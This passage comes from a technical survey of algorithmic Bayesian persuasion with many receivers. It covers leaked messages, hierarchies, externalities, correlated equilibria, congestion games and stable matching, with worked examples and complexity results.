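The two members of a pair see the same messages and so act alike. The company can get exactly five adopters only from two pairs and the unpaired client, but he is available only half the time when the software is bad. Otherwise it has to persuade three pairs, one client more than it needs. In a circle, each client sees a message that his neighbor does not, so there are no dominating pairs and the company can do as well as with private messages. The five additional links raise the probability that bad software reaches five clients from 83 to 90 percent.

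Overlapping channels can also make an easy computation hard. Babichenko and colleagues consider objectives such as a lobbyist's, who faces several committees and earns a fixed amount for each one in which enough members adopt. With two states, she can easily compute both her best private scheme, by treating each committee separately, and her best public scheme. Babichenko and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard when the communication structure can be arbitrary.

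### Messages that leak

In these models the sender knows who sees which messages. Haghtalab and colleagues study a sender who must choose her scheme before she knows which private messages will leak.

In one example, a seller has three buyers with persuasion levels of 1, 0.5 and 0.001. With nested recommendations, the seller's payoff in the bad state is about 0.90. That scheme tells everyone to adopt in the good state, so a single leaked "decline" proves that the product is bad. If buyer 3 always posts his message online, the seller's payoff in the bad state falls to 0.002. Spread-out recommendations have the same weakness.

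The remedy is to send some "decline" messages in the good state as well. Suppose each receiver may see up to $k$ messages meant for others, and the sender wants him to follow an "adopt" message whichever of them he sees. In the good state, she flips a fair coin for each receiver to decide whether to tell him to adopt. Any particular combination of his own "adopt" and $k$ leaked messages then has probability $2^{-(k+1)}$. In the bad state, she uses her private scheme with probability $2^{-(k+1)}$ and otherwise tells everyone to decline. Receiver $i$ hears "adopt" in the bad state with probability at most $a_i2^{-(k+1)}$, so he still adopts whatever leaked messages he sees. With one leak, the seller keeps a quarter of her payoff in the bad state, or 0.22. The coin flips also reduce her sales in the good state. If most of her payoff comes from that state, she does better to reveal the true state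 to everyone, since leaks then make no difference. The better of the two schemes always earns at least $2^{-(k+2)}$ of the private optimum.

For submodular objectives the loss is much smaller. In the good state, the sender tells each receiver to adopt with probability $1/k$ instead of 1/2. In the bad state, she draws a set from her private scheme and keeps each member with probability $1/k$. Because she thins by the same factor in both states, the thinning doesn't change the relative likelihood of a leaked "adopt" in the two states. She therefore has to hold back only enough to allow for up to $k$ leaked "decline" messages, which she does by using the scheme with probability $(1-1/k)^k$. A submodular objective keeps at least $1/k$ of its value when each adopter stays with probability $1/k$. With ten leaks, she therefore keeps at least 3.5 percent of her payoff in the bad state, compared with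 0.05 percent from fair coins.

Neither guarantee can be improved by more than a constant factor. For supermodular objectives, Haghtalab and colleagues use an example in which receivers have levels of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the good state is extremely rare. The sender earns $2^i$ for each $i$ such that receivers 1 to $i$ all adopt. With nested private messages, each receiver adds about 1 to her expected payoff, so the total grows in proportion to $n$. With a public message, the total stays below a constant. About $\log_2 n$ leaks per receiver are enough to reduce her payoff to a constant, which is ten leaks per receiver when there are 1,024 receivers.

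The worst-case requirement applies only to the advice to adopt. If receivers advised to decline also had to keep declining whatever they saw, then with two or more leaks and distinct persuasion levels, only schemes that remain persuasive in public would qualify.

Haghtalab and colleagues also consider a weaker goal, in which the sender cares only about her average payoff. Leaks follow a known random pattern, and receivers respond to whatever they see. Suppose one of the three buyers, chosen at random, posts his message. The nested scheme then earns 0.52 on average in the bad state. The seller does better by telling buyer 3 to decline in both states, so that his message gives no information, and telling buyer 2 to adopt half the time in the bad state. This approach, which they call *masking*, raises her average to 0.81, though she gives up buyer 3's purchase in the good state.

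The next table gives the fraction of the private optimum that the sender can keep, up to constant factors, on the least favorable instance.

| Which messages leak | Supermodular | Submodular |
|---|---|---|
| Any $k$ per receiver, worst case | $1/2^k$ or $1/n$, whichever is larger | $1/k$ |
| $k$ random receivers' messages, to one other receiver | A constant | A constant |
| $k$ random receivers' messages, shared among themselves | At least $1/k$ | A constant, unless nearly everyone shares |
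| $k$ random receivers' messages, to everyone | At least $1/k$ | At least $1/k$ |
| $k$ random messages to each receiver, drawn separately | At least $1/2^k$ or $1/n$, whichever is larger | At least $1/k$ |

For supermodular objectives, Haghtalab and colleagues show that nested schemes can't do much better than $1/k$ in the third and fourth rows, but other schemes might. Finding the best scheme is hard because recommendations are no longer enough. The sender can gain from messages that are informative only in combination, such as "adopt if your message matches your neighbor's". Even with two messages per receiver, the straightforward method requires a separate linear program for each possible pattern of responses, and the number of patterns is doubly exponential in the number of receivers.

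### Hierarchies

In many organizations, access to messages follows the chain of command. Zabarnyi's *Designing Information in a Forest* (2026) considers receivers who each have at most one direct supervisor and who see their own messages and those of everyone below them. The hierarchy is therefore a *forest*, a collection of separate trees. As in the 2016 work, there are two states, two actions and a monotone objective.

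His example has three receivers, two equally likely states, and a sender who needs two of the receivers to adopt. Receiver 1 gains 1 from adopting in the good state and loses 1 in the bad one, which gives a persuasion level of 1. Receivers 2 and 3 gain 1 in the good state and lose 2 in the bad one, so each has a persuasion level of 1/2 and adopts only if they believe the good state has probability at least 2/3.

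With private messages, the sender always succeeds. Receiver 1 gets no information and adopts. In the bad state, the sender flips a coin to decide whether receiver 2 or receiver 3 gets the message "adopt".

Now suppose the receivers form a chain, in which receiver 1 sees everything and receiver 2 sees receiver 3's messages. If receiver 3 holds the belief $p_3$, receiver 2's belief averages $p_3$, because he knows everything receiver 3 knows and possibly more. He therefore reaches 2/3 with probability at most $\tfrac32p_3$. If $p_3$ is below 2/3, the sender needs receiver 2, so her chance of success is also at most $\tfrac32p_3$. If $p_3$ is 2/3 or more, this limit is at least 1 and holds trivially. Since $p_3$ averages 1/2, she succeeds with probability at most 3/4. She can achieve this with a public message, by recommending adoption always in the good state and half the time in the bad one.

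If receiver 1 sees the messages sent to receivers 2 and 3, who do not see each other's, the optimum is 5/6. The private scheme fails because receiver 1 would know that the state is bad whenever the other two got different advice. The sender therefore has to give them different advice in the good state too.

| Receiver 2 hears | Receiver 3 hears | Probability if good | Probability if bad | Receiver 1's belief | Who adopts |
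|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | Adopt | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | All three |
| Adopt | Decline | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 and 2 |
| Decline | Adopt | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 and 3 |
| Decline | Decline | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | Nobody |

She always succeeds in the good state and succeeds two-thirds of the time in the bad one. Zabarnyi's algorithm for anonymous objectives confirms that this is optimal, and a short calculation gives the same answer. Let $x$ be the probability, in the good state, that exactly one of receivers 2 and 3 adopts. In the bad state, let $y$ be the probability that exactly one of them adopts together with receiver 1, and $z$ the probability that both adopt. Receiver 1 can see when exactly one of them will adopt, and his level is 1, so $y\le x$. On average, at most half as many of receivers 2 and 3 adopt in the bad state as in the good one, so

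$$y+2z\;\le\;\tfrac12\big(x+2(1-x)\big)=1-\tfrac x2 .$$

Adding half of the first inequality gives $\tfrac32y+2z\le1$, so $y+z$, her chance of success in the bad state, is at most 2/3.

### When nested recommendations still work

Nested recommendations still work in a hierarchy if every supervisor is at least as hard to persuade as everyone below him. When he hears "adopt", so does everyone he oversees, so he learns nothing new from their messages. The sender then gets the private optimum for any supermodular objective. But if he oversees someone more skeptical than he is, that person's "decline" will sometimes reveal the bad state to him, just as a leaked one does.

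For the shop with three customers, whose persuasion levels are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, sales depend on the order of the chain. With the most skeptical customer at the top and the easiest to persuade at the bottom, the shop sells 1.8 units on average, as many as with private messages. In the reverse order, it sells 1.4, no more than with a public message.

### Exact algorithms for additive and anonymous objectives

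For additive objectives in any forest, Zabarnyi computes the exact optimum with a small linear program. The sender loses nothing by limiting each receiver's belief to 0, 1 and the thresholds at which some receiver starts to adopt. The variables are the probabilities that each receiver holds each of these beliefs, so 30 receivers need at most 960. The program requires each receiver's belief to average to the prior. It also requires a supervisor's belief to be distributed as his subordinate's could be if the subordinate learned something more. Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica proved in 2022 that in a forest, every set of distributions that meets these two conditions can be achieved by some scheme. An earlier algorithm by Babichenko and colleagues only gets within any chosen additive error of the optimum, but it also allows any fixed number of states and more than two actions.

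For an anonymous objective, the sender also has to consider which receivers adopt together. A full linear program would need a separate condition for each combination of messages that a supervisor might see. Zabarnyi replaces it with a program that tracks only each receiver's belief and the number of adopters below him. The sender can implement any solution of this program. She first uses the true state to draw the belief and count for each receiver at the top. She then draws the pairs for each group of subordinates from their supervisor's pair alone, so the supervisor learns nothing more about the state from who adopts below him.

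This program still has exponentially many variables, so Zabarnyi solves its dual with the ellipsoid method. The subroutine that finds violated constraints works up each tree from the bottom. For every receiver, belief and count, it finds the lowest-weight combination of beliefs and counts below him, adding one subordinate at a time. The algorithm runs in polynomial time. The optimal scheme may use too many combinations of messages to list, but the sender can quickly draw messages from it.

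### Supermodular objectives become hard

In a hierarchy, unlike under nested recommendations, the sets of adopters may not form a single order. Zabarnyi uses this to prove that there is no FPTAS for supermodular objectives unless P = NP, even when the hierarchy consists of separate chains of three receivers.

He starts from *max-cut*, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Each vertex becomes a chain of three receivers, in which the top one adopts at a belief of 4/5, the middle one at 1/4 and the bottom one at 3/4. The two states are equally likely. The sender's objective is a weighted sum of three supermodular parts. The weights are so unequal that she maximizes the first part, then the second as far as the first allows, and then the third.

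The first part of the objective is additive and fixes the beliefs within each chain. The middle receiver always adopts, which keeps the bottom receiver's belief from falling below 1/4. The top and bottom receivers sometimes both adopt, sometimes both decline, and sometimes only the top or only the bottom one adopts. The two outcomes with a single adopter cannot be nested, since neither set of adopters contains the other. The second part rewards the sender when all chains have the same number of adopters at the same time, so whenever one chain has a single adopter among its top and bottom receivers, every chain does.

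The third part rewards the sender for each edge of the graph when the top receiver of one endpoint's chain and the bottom receiver of the other's adopt together. Sometimes, in the bad state, every chain has exactly one adopter among its top and bottom receivers. That adopter is equally often the top or the bottom receiver, and an edge counts only if its two chains differ. The sender therefore does best to divide the vertices along a maximum cut and have the two groups swap roles half the time. With $e$ edges and a maximum cut of size $c$, the third part is worth $(15e+c)/16$. An FPTAS could compute the total precisely enough to reveal $c$, because the weights grow only polynomially with the size of the graph. The cut contributes only a tiny share of the sender's total payoff, though, so the theorem does not rule out a PTAS.

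### Approximate schemes for deep hierarchies

Let $h$ be the depth of the forest, the largest number of steps from a top receiver down to someone he oversees. For supermodular objectives, Zabarnyi gives a polynomial-time scheme that achieves at least $1/(h+1)$ of the optimum. A chain of three receivers has depth 2, so the scheme achieves at least a third.

In the bad state, the sender uses the nested scheme with probability $1/(h+1)$ and otherwise tells everyone to decline. In the good state, she picks a level of the hierarchy at random and tells everyone on or above it to adopt. She advises the people below each receiver on that level as she would under the nested scheme in the bad state when he hears "adopt". Any "decline" that a supervisor sees below him can then also occur in the good state, often enough that he still complies. If she picks the lowest level, everyone hears "adopt", so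 she gets at least $1/(h+1)$ of her private payoff in the good state as well.

For submodular objectives, the guarantee is $(1-1/e)/(h+1)$, about 21 percent for chains of three. The sender picks a level at random, announces it, and sends messages only to the receivers on it. Receivers on the same level do not oversee each other, so she can use a private scheme that gets at least $1-1/e$ of the optimum for that level. Because the objective is submodular, the values of the adopters on each level add up to at least the value of all adopters together, so a random level is worth at least $1/(h+1)$ of the total on average. The factor $1-1/e$ is the best possible when $h=0$, but nobody has shown that the loss has to grow with depth for either class.

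### Receivers with several supervisors

The exact algorithm for anonymous objectives relies on the hierarchy being a forest, where each receiver has at most one supervisor. Zabarnyi proves that if receivers can have several supervisors, there is no FPTAS for these objectives unless P = NP, even with two levels and an objective that takes only the values 0, 1/2 and 1.

The proof reduces from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of sets contains $b$ sets whose union has at most $k$ elements. There is one receiver for each set, who adopts only if he is certain that the state is good, and one for each of the $l$ elements, who adopts unless he learns something bad. Each element's receiver oversees the receivers of all the sets that contain it. The two states are equally likely. The sender earns 1 if at least $l+b$ receivers adopt, and 1/2 if fewer do but at least $l-k$ adopt.

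To earn 1 in the good state, the sender must reveal the truth to $b$ of the set receivers. In the bad state, every receiver who oversees one of those $b$ then also learns the truth and declines. If the $b$ sets have at most $k$ elements between them, at least $l-k$ element receivers still adopt, and she earns 3/4 on average. If no such sets exist, her payoff is below 3/4 by at least $1/(2l^2k^2)$, a gap that an FPTAS could detect.

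## 2019–2026: receivers whose choices affect one another

All the algorithms so far assume no externalities among receivers, but a receiver's payoff often depends on what the others do. An investor's money is safer when others invest too, a driver loses time when others take the same road, and a committee member's vote matters most when it decides the outcome. In these cases, a receiver who gets a message has to work out what the others probably heard and how they will respond.

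### Advice that depends on what the others do

Suppose the founder needs one investor and has only two to approach. The company is good with probability 1/3. An investor in a good company gains 1, whatever the other does. In a bad company, he loses 3 if he invests alone but 1 if the other invests too, because the company then survives long enough to repay most of the money. An investor who declines gets 0.

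The founder can still limit herself to recommending actions, as long as the receivers play the equilibrium she prefers. But each receiver now does best to follow his recommendation only if the others follow theirs. In 2016 Bergemann and Morris described everything a sender can achieve in this way. A *Bayes correlated equilibrium* is a joint distribution of states and actions that some signaling scheme can bring about when every receiver best-responds. Let $x(\theta,a)$ be the probability that the state is $\theta$ and the receivers take the actions $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$, and let $a_{-i}$ be the actions of everyone except receiver $i$. If $v_i$ is receiver $i$'s payoff and $f_\theta$ the sender's objective, her best scheme solves the following program, which Dughmi gives in this form:

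$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize}\quad & \sum_{\theta,a}x(\theta,a)\,f_\theta(a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{\theta,\,a_{-i}}x(\theta,a_i,a_{-i})\big[v_i(\theta,a_i,a_{-i})-v_i(\theta,a_i',a_{-i})\big]\ge0\quad\text{for all } i,\ a_i,\ a_i',\\
& \sum_a x(\theta,a)=\lambda(\theta)\quad\text{for every state }\theta,\qquad x\ge0 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line of constraints makes each receiver prefer the recommended action $a_i$ to every alternative $a_i'$. The brackets contain the other receivers' actions, which drop out when there are no externalities. With externalities, the sender can also no longer ignore the constraints on the advice to decline. Without them, she could always tell a receiver who would rather adopt to do so without lowering a monotone objective, but now his adoption may discourage someone else from adopting, as when one more driver joins a crowded road.

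With two investors the program has eight variables, four constraints on the advice and two on the probabilities. Writing G and B for the good and bad states, A for adopting and D for declining, investor 1 follows the advice to invest if

$$x(G,AA)+x(G,AD)-x(B,AA)-3\,x(B,AD)\;\ge\;0 .$$

In the best solution, the founder tells both investors to adopt whenever the company is good and half the time when it is bad. She finds an investor with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Without externalities, a founder with this objective would do best to advise only one investor at a time in the bad state. Here she could advise each with probability 1/6, and her success rate would fall to 5/9. A lone investor loses 3, while two who invest together lose 2 in total, so investors will follow bad-state recommendations more often when she makes them jointly.

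### Where the separation argument breaks

The program has one variable for each row of the payoff table, so its size is polynomial in the size of the input when the input is the full table. With 30 investors, the table has more than a billion rows per state, too many to write out. A compact description might instead give each investor's payoff from investing alone and the effect of every other investor on it, which takes 900 numbers per state. The program still has more than a billion variables per state, so its size is exponential in the size of this shorter input.

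Without externalities, the ellipsoid method solved such programs through the dual, using a subroutine that maximized the sender's objective plus a fixed weight for each adopter. The dual still exists with externalities. In the example, a dual weight of 1/2 on each investor's payoff adds half of that payoff to the founder's. In the good state, her adjusted payoff is 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 2. In the bad state, it is 0 if both invest or neither does, and −1/2 if only one does. Averaged over the two states, the best choices give 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, which proves that her scheme is optimal.

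The subroutine is what changes. It now has to maximize

$$f_\theta(S)+\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i\,u_i(\theta,S),$$

plus a similar term for each receiver who hears "decline". Here $\alpha_i$ is the price and $u_i(\theta,S)$ is what receiver $i$ gains by adopting when exactly the set $S$ adopts. His weight depends on who else is in the set, so the sum is no longer additive. Suppose the sender counts adopters and each adopter loses heavily for every neighbor in a network who also adopts. At equal prices, the best set is then the largest independent set of the network, which is NP-hard to find. Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2011), in *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games*, study this subroutine for a sender who wants to maximize the players' total payoff. They show that a fast algorithm for it is enough to find her optimum.

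### A sender with nothing to reveal

The difficulty remains even if the state is common knowledge. The sender then has no information to offer, but she can still coordinate the receivers. The outcomes she can reach are the *correlated equilibria*, which Aumann introduced in 1974.

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008), in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, illustrate correlated equilibria with two drivers approaching a crossing. If both stop, each gets 4. If only one goes, he gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both go, each gets 0. A traffic light that picks one driver at random to go gives them a total of 6. A mediator can raise the average total to 6.67 by choosing with equal probability among the three outcomes without a crash and telling each driver only his own instruction. A driver told to stop thinks the other is equally likely to stop or go, so he expects 2.5 whether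 he stops or goes. A driver told to go knows that the other was told to stop, so he expects 5 from going and 4 from stopping.

For games with many players, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds *some* correlated equilibrium. It covers nearly all the compactly described games then in use, including games on networks and congestion games. The algorithm uses the dual of the linear program for correlated equilibrium, which assigns a weight to each possible deviation. It treats the weights as rates at which a player switches from one action to another. If every player randomizes independently according to the long-run frequencies of this switching, the weighted gains and losses from deviating cancel exactly. Because this holds for all weights, the dual has no solution. The algorithm still runs the ellipsoid method on the dual, collects the independent randomizations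 it produces, and mixes them into an equilibrium. Rounding could make the original version miss an exact equilibrium. Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2013) fixed this problem in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*.

The cancellation does not help a sender who wants the *best* equilibrium. Her objective adds a term to each constraint of the dual, so the cancellation no longer proves that some constraint fails. She instead has to find a single outcome whose adjusted value is high enough. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden prove that maximizing the players' total payoff over correlated equilibria is NP-hard in most of the same games.

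One of their proofs turns a logical formula into a game with one player for each variable and one for each three-variable clause. A variable's player chooses true or false and always gets 0. A clause's player names one of its variables and gets 1 if that variable's value makes the clause true. An equilibrium is easy to find, because the variables can take any values as long as each clause's player names a variable that makes the clause true, if there is one. But the clause players can all get 1 only if the formula is satisfiable, so an algorithm that finds the best equilibrium would also decide satisfiability.

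Even roughly approximating the best correlated equilibrium can be as hard as finding it. *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (2015) proves that for compactly described games in general, it is NP-hard to find a correlated equilibrium whose total payoff is any better than the worst one's. This holds even if players must decide whether to follow the advice before they hear it. The paper also shows how to compute near-optimal approximate equilibria in *aggregative* games, where each player's payoff depends on the others only through a summary of their actions.

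Finding even one equilibrium can also be hard if each player has exponentially many options. In *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, Anagnostides, Golowich and Daskalakis (2026) prove that when players choose points in regions defined by linear inequalities, even an approximate correlated equilibrium is as hard to find as a Nash equilibrium, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) gives an FPTAS for a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which players consider only a limited family of deviations.

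Games with several moves raise a similar problem. In *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2025) study a mediator who gives each player a complete plan at the start. They construct small games in which every optimal equilibrium mixes exponentially many combinations of plans, so the mediator cannot write down her optimal scheme as a short list.

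### Payoffs that depend on counts or follow a tree

The subroutine is easy in *anonymous* games, where a receiver cares how many others take each action but not who they are. Suppose there are two actions and the sender also cares only about the number of adopters. Once that number $k$ is fixed, so are each receiver's payoffs from adopting and from declining, and his weight is fixed again. The best set of size $k$ is the $k$ receivers with the highest weights, so the sender compares $n+1$ sets in each state, one for each $k$. For more actions, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden assign players to actions with a network-flow algorithm.

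They also solve games on networks that are trees or close to trees, if each player is affected only by his neighbors. Jiang and Leyton-Brown extend this to players with many neighbors whose effects add up. Their algorithm starts from the leaves of the tree. For each action a player might take, it computes the best total his branch can reach, not counting what he gets from the player above him. This approach fails in games such as general congestion games, because a player's payoff after switching roads depends on the traffic on the other road, which his current payoff does not reflect.

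### Receivers who encourage one another

In 2019, Arieli and Babichenko extended their result for supermodular objectives to receivers whose payoffs depend on one another's choices. A short argument shows that nested recommendations remain optimal if a receiver's gain from adopting never falls when others adopt, and each further adopter raises it by at least as much as the one before.

Suppose a scheme sometimes recommends adoption to a set $S$ and sometimes to a set $T$ in the same state, and neither set contains the other. Moving a little probability, in equal amounts, from $S$ and $T$ to their union and intersection does not lower a supermodular objective. A receiver in both sets gains at least as much in total as before. A receiver in only one adopts as often as before but in a larger group, so he does not lose either. Repeating this step leaves, in each state, sets that are nested one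 inside another. Advice to decline does not break the argument, because a receiver who would rather adopt can do so every time, which only encourages the others.

The same conditions make the subroutine's problem supermodular, so a standard algorithm solves it in polynomial time for any number of states. The example with 30 investors and 900 numbers per state is therefore easy if all the investors' effects on one another are positive and the sender's objective is supermodular. When effects can have either sign, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden list these games among the NP-hard ones.

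Externalities may change the nested order. Without them, the order follows the persuasion levels, but with them, a receiver who is hard to persuade may belong near the front if his adoption reassures many others.

### A few types of receiver

*Bayesian Persuasion with Externalities* (Shaki, Gan and Kraus, 2025) assumes that the receivers fall into a small number of types, which are groups of interchangeable receivers whose payoffs the sender knows. Everyone's payoff depends only on how many receivers of each type take each action. If thirty receivers form three types of ten and each chooses between two actions, there are only 1,331 possible combinations of these counts.

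The model also lets up to $d$ receivers abandon the advice together. If $d$, the number of types and the number of actions are all fixed, the best scheme can be computed in polynomial time for public messages, private messages, and an intermediate case in which the recommendations are public but further information is private. If $d$ is part of the input, all three problems are NP-hard.

When receivers can deviate jointly, recommendations alone are also no longer enough. In one example, two receivers follow the sender's recommendations unless both agree to switch. Switching together would give 10 to one and 0 to the other, depending on the state. If they do not know the state, each expects 5 from switching, which is more than he gets by following the recommendation. If the sender tells them the state, the one who would get 0 refuses. Her messages must therefore give at least one member of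 every group that could deviate enough information to refuse.

Their main example is a drug company that needs a majority of the votes on a committee of two senior members, with two votes each, and three junior members, with one vote each. The drug is safe with probability 1/4. Members get 0 if the committee rejects the drug. The next table, derived from the members' payoffs, shows what a member gains by voting to approve rather than reject.

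| Member | Drug | His vote decides | Drug passes anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | Safe | +1 | +2 |
| Senior | Unsafe | −3 | −1 |
| Junior | Safe | +1 | +3 |
| Junior | Unsafe | −3 | −5 |

Senior members mind approving an unsafe drug most when their votes are decisive, while junior members mind it most when theirs are not. If members can only deviate alone, the best private scheme recommends approval to everyone when the drug is safe. When it is unsafe, the company recommends approval to one senior and two junior members with probability 11/27, and to both senior and two junior members with probability 1/18, choosing the members at random. Otherwise it tells everyone to reject. An unsafe drug therefore passes 46 percent of the time. The first group is exactly large enough to win, so all three votes are decisive. Approving as part of the second group is less bad for senior members but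 worse for junior members. Mixing the two leaves both senior and junior members only just willing to follow a recommendation to approve.

Without externalities, the sender can solve a separate private persuasion problem for each receiver only if its objective is additive, so the claim in Shaki and colleagues' introduction that this case is trivial holds only for such objectives. A company that needs a majority of receivers would still have to correlate its recommendations, and for submodular objectives the problem is NP-hard to approximate beyond a factor of 1 − 1/e.

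### Drivers who share roads

In a *singleton congestion game*, each player chooses one resource, such as a road, and the cost of using it rises with the number of users. *Algorithmic Information Design in Multi-Player Games* (Zhou, Nguyen and Xu, 2021) studies a sender who knows the state of the roads and wants to minimize the players' total cost.

In their example, two drivers choose among three roads. One of the first two roads is clear and the other is blocked, and each is equally likely to be the clear one. The clear road costs a driver nothing if only one uses it and 1 each if both do. The blocked road costs each driver 2, and the third road always costs each driver just under 1.2.

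| What the drivers learn | What they do | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Take one uncertain road each | 2 |
| Everything | Both take the clear road | 2 |
| Best public message, right 80 percent of the time | One takes the road that is probably clear, one takes the third | Just under 1.6 |
| Everything to one driver, nothing to the other | One takes the clear road, one takes the third | Just under 1.2 |

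The uninformed driver avoids the first two roads because whichever he picks is either blocked or already in use by the other.

For a fixed number of roads, Zhou and colleagues compute both the best public and the best private scheme in polynomial time. For each state, the private algorithm tracks the probability that a given driver takes a given road and that each road has a given number of drivers. With 30 drivers and three roads, this takes 44,640 variables per state, while there are 206 trillion ways to assign drivers to roads. The sender draws the number of drivers on each road from the solution, then uses a flow algorithm to draw an assignment that matches those numbers. Drivers may differ in which roads are open to them.

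If the number of roads can grow, there is no FPTAS for public messages unless P = NP. For private messages, Zhou and colleagues prove that the subroutine's problem is NP-hard, even if all roads have the same linear cost, but they only conjecture that finding the best correlated equilibrium is NP-hard too. The proof doesn't settle the conjecture because the subroutine has to handle every combination of prices, and the hard combinations might never come up in solving an actual game. The conjecture would be surprising if true, because polynomial-time algorithms already find both the best Nash equilibrium of these games and the best equilibrium for players who must accept the advice in advance.

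### Matching

In *Persuading Stable Matching* (Shaki, Gan and Kraus, 2025), the sender pairs members of two groups, such as interns and firms. The pairing must be *stable*, meaning that no intern and firm would both prefer each other to their assigned partners.

One of their examples has two interns, two firms and two equally likely states. The sender wants to place intern 1 at firm 1 and intern 2 at firm 2. The only threat is that intern 1 and firm 2 leave their assigned partners for each other. Intern 1 values firm 1 at 0 in both states, and firm 2 at −1 in the first state and 2 in the second. Firm 2 values intern 1 at 0 in both states, and intern 2 at −2 in the first state and 1 in the second. If both know the state, intern 1 prefers to stay in the first state and firm 2 prefers to stay in the second, so the pairing holds. Without information, intern 1 expects 0.5 from firm 2 and firm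 2 expects −0.5 from intern 2, so they leave together. The sender must therefore reveal information about the state as well as announce the pairing.

For a fixed number of types, Shaki and colleagues find the best scheme in polynomial time, whether the additional information is public or private. The pairing is always public. Fixing only the number of states is not enough, because even with one state, when there is nothing to reveal, finding the best stable matching is NP-hard if participants may be indifferent between partners. Under a condition that excludes such ties, similar to the one Xu uses for public messages, the public problem is solvable in polynomial time for a fixed number of states, but the private problem remains NP-hard.

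### Which equilibrium the receivers play

The program for the best Bayes correlated equilibrium assumes that receivers follow the recommendations whenever doing so is an equilibrium, but ignoring them may be an equilibrium too. No member of the drug committee has the four votes needed to pass a drug, so if everyone else rejects, a single member cannot change the outcome. Unanimous rejection is therefore an equilibrium whatever the company reveals, and the company's 46 percent success rate for unsafe drugs depends on the members not playing it. If two senior members can deviate together from unanimous rejection, they have enough votes to pass the drug, and they have a reason to do so when they are sure it is safe.

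The founder with two investors has the same problem. Under her best scheme, an investor who hears "adopt" believes that the company is good with probability 1/2. He is willing to invest if the other does, but he expects to lose 1 by investing alone, so both may decline. Now suppose that the investors always play the equilibrium with the least investment. To find it, start with both declining after every message, and let an investor switch whenever he strictly prefers to invest given who has already switched. When both end up investing in a bad company, the first to switch did so expecting to lose 3 and the second expecting to lose at least 1. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the probabilities that one or both invest in the bad state. The expected gains in the good state must cover these losses, so

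$$\tfrac23\,(3P_1+4P_2)\;\le\;\tfrac13\times2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad 3P_1+4P_2\le1 .$$

In the bad state, the founder can therefore find an investor at most a third of the time. She can get as close to this limit as she likes by advising one investor at a time, so the spread-out scheme is best. Under this scheme, an investor who hears "adopt" wants to invest regardless of what the other does.

| The founder needs | Success rate in her preferred equilibrium | Success rate in her worst equilibrium |
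|---|---|---|
| At least one investor | 2/3 | 5/9 |
| Both investors | 2/3 | 1/2 |

If she needs both investors, recommendations alone cannot bring her success rate close to 1/2. One investor would have to be willing to invest even if the other did not, so she can recommend investing with probability at most 1/6 in the bad state, which gives a success rate of 4/9. She does better by sending numbers. She puts the investors in a random order, picks a large number at random, and sends it to the first investor and the next higher number to the second. An investor who gets 57 knows that the other has 56 or 58, with equal probability. If everyone with a lower number invests, his expected loss in a bad company is 2 rather than 3. She makes the lowest number convincing by sometimes sending it to both investors when the company is good. Investors with that number then invest, so those with the next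 number do too, and so on. In the bad state she can send such messages almost a quarter of the time.

A hardness proof for one way of choosing equilibria may not apply to another. For their algorithms, Zhou and colleagues assume that drivers play the equilibrium with the lowest total cost. For their hardness result on public messages, they judge the algorithm's scheme by its best equilibrium and compare it with the lowest cost the sender could guarantee if drivers always played the worst one. Even with this advantage for the algorithm, getting within a factor of 1 + 1/(5N) of the benchmark is NP-hard, where N is the number of drivers.
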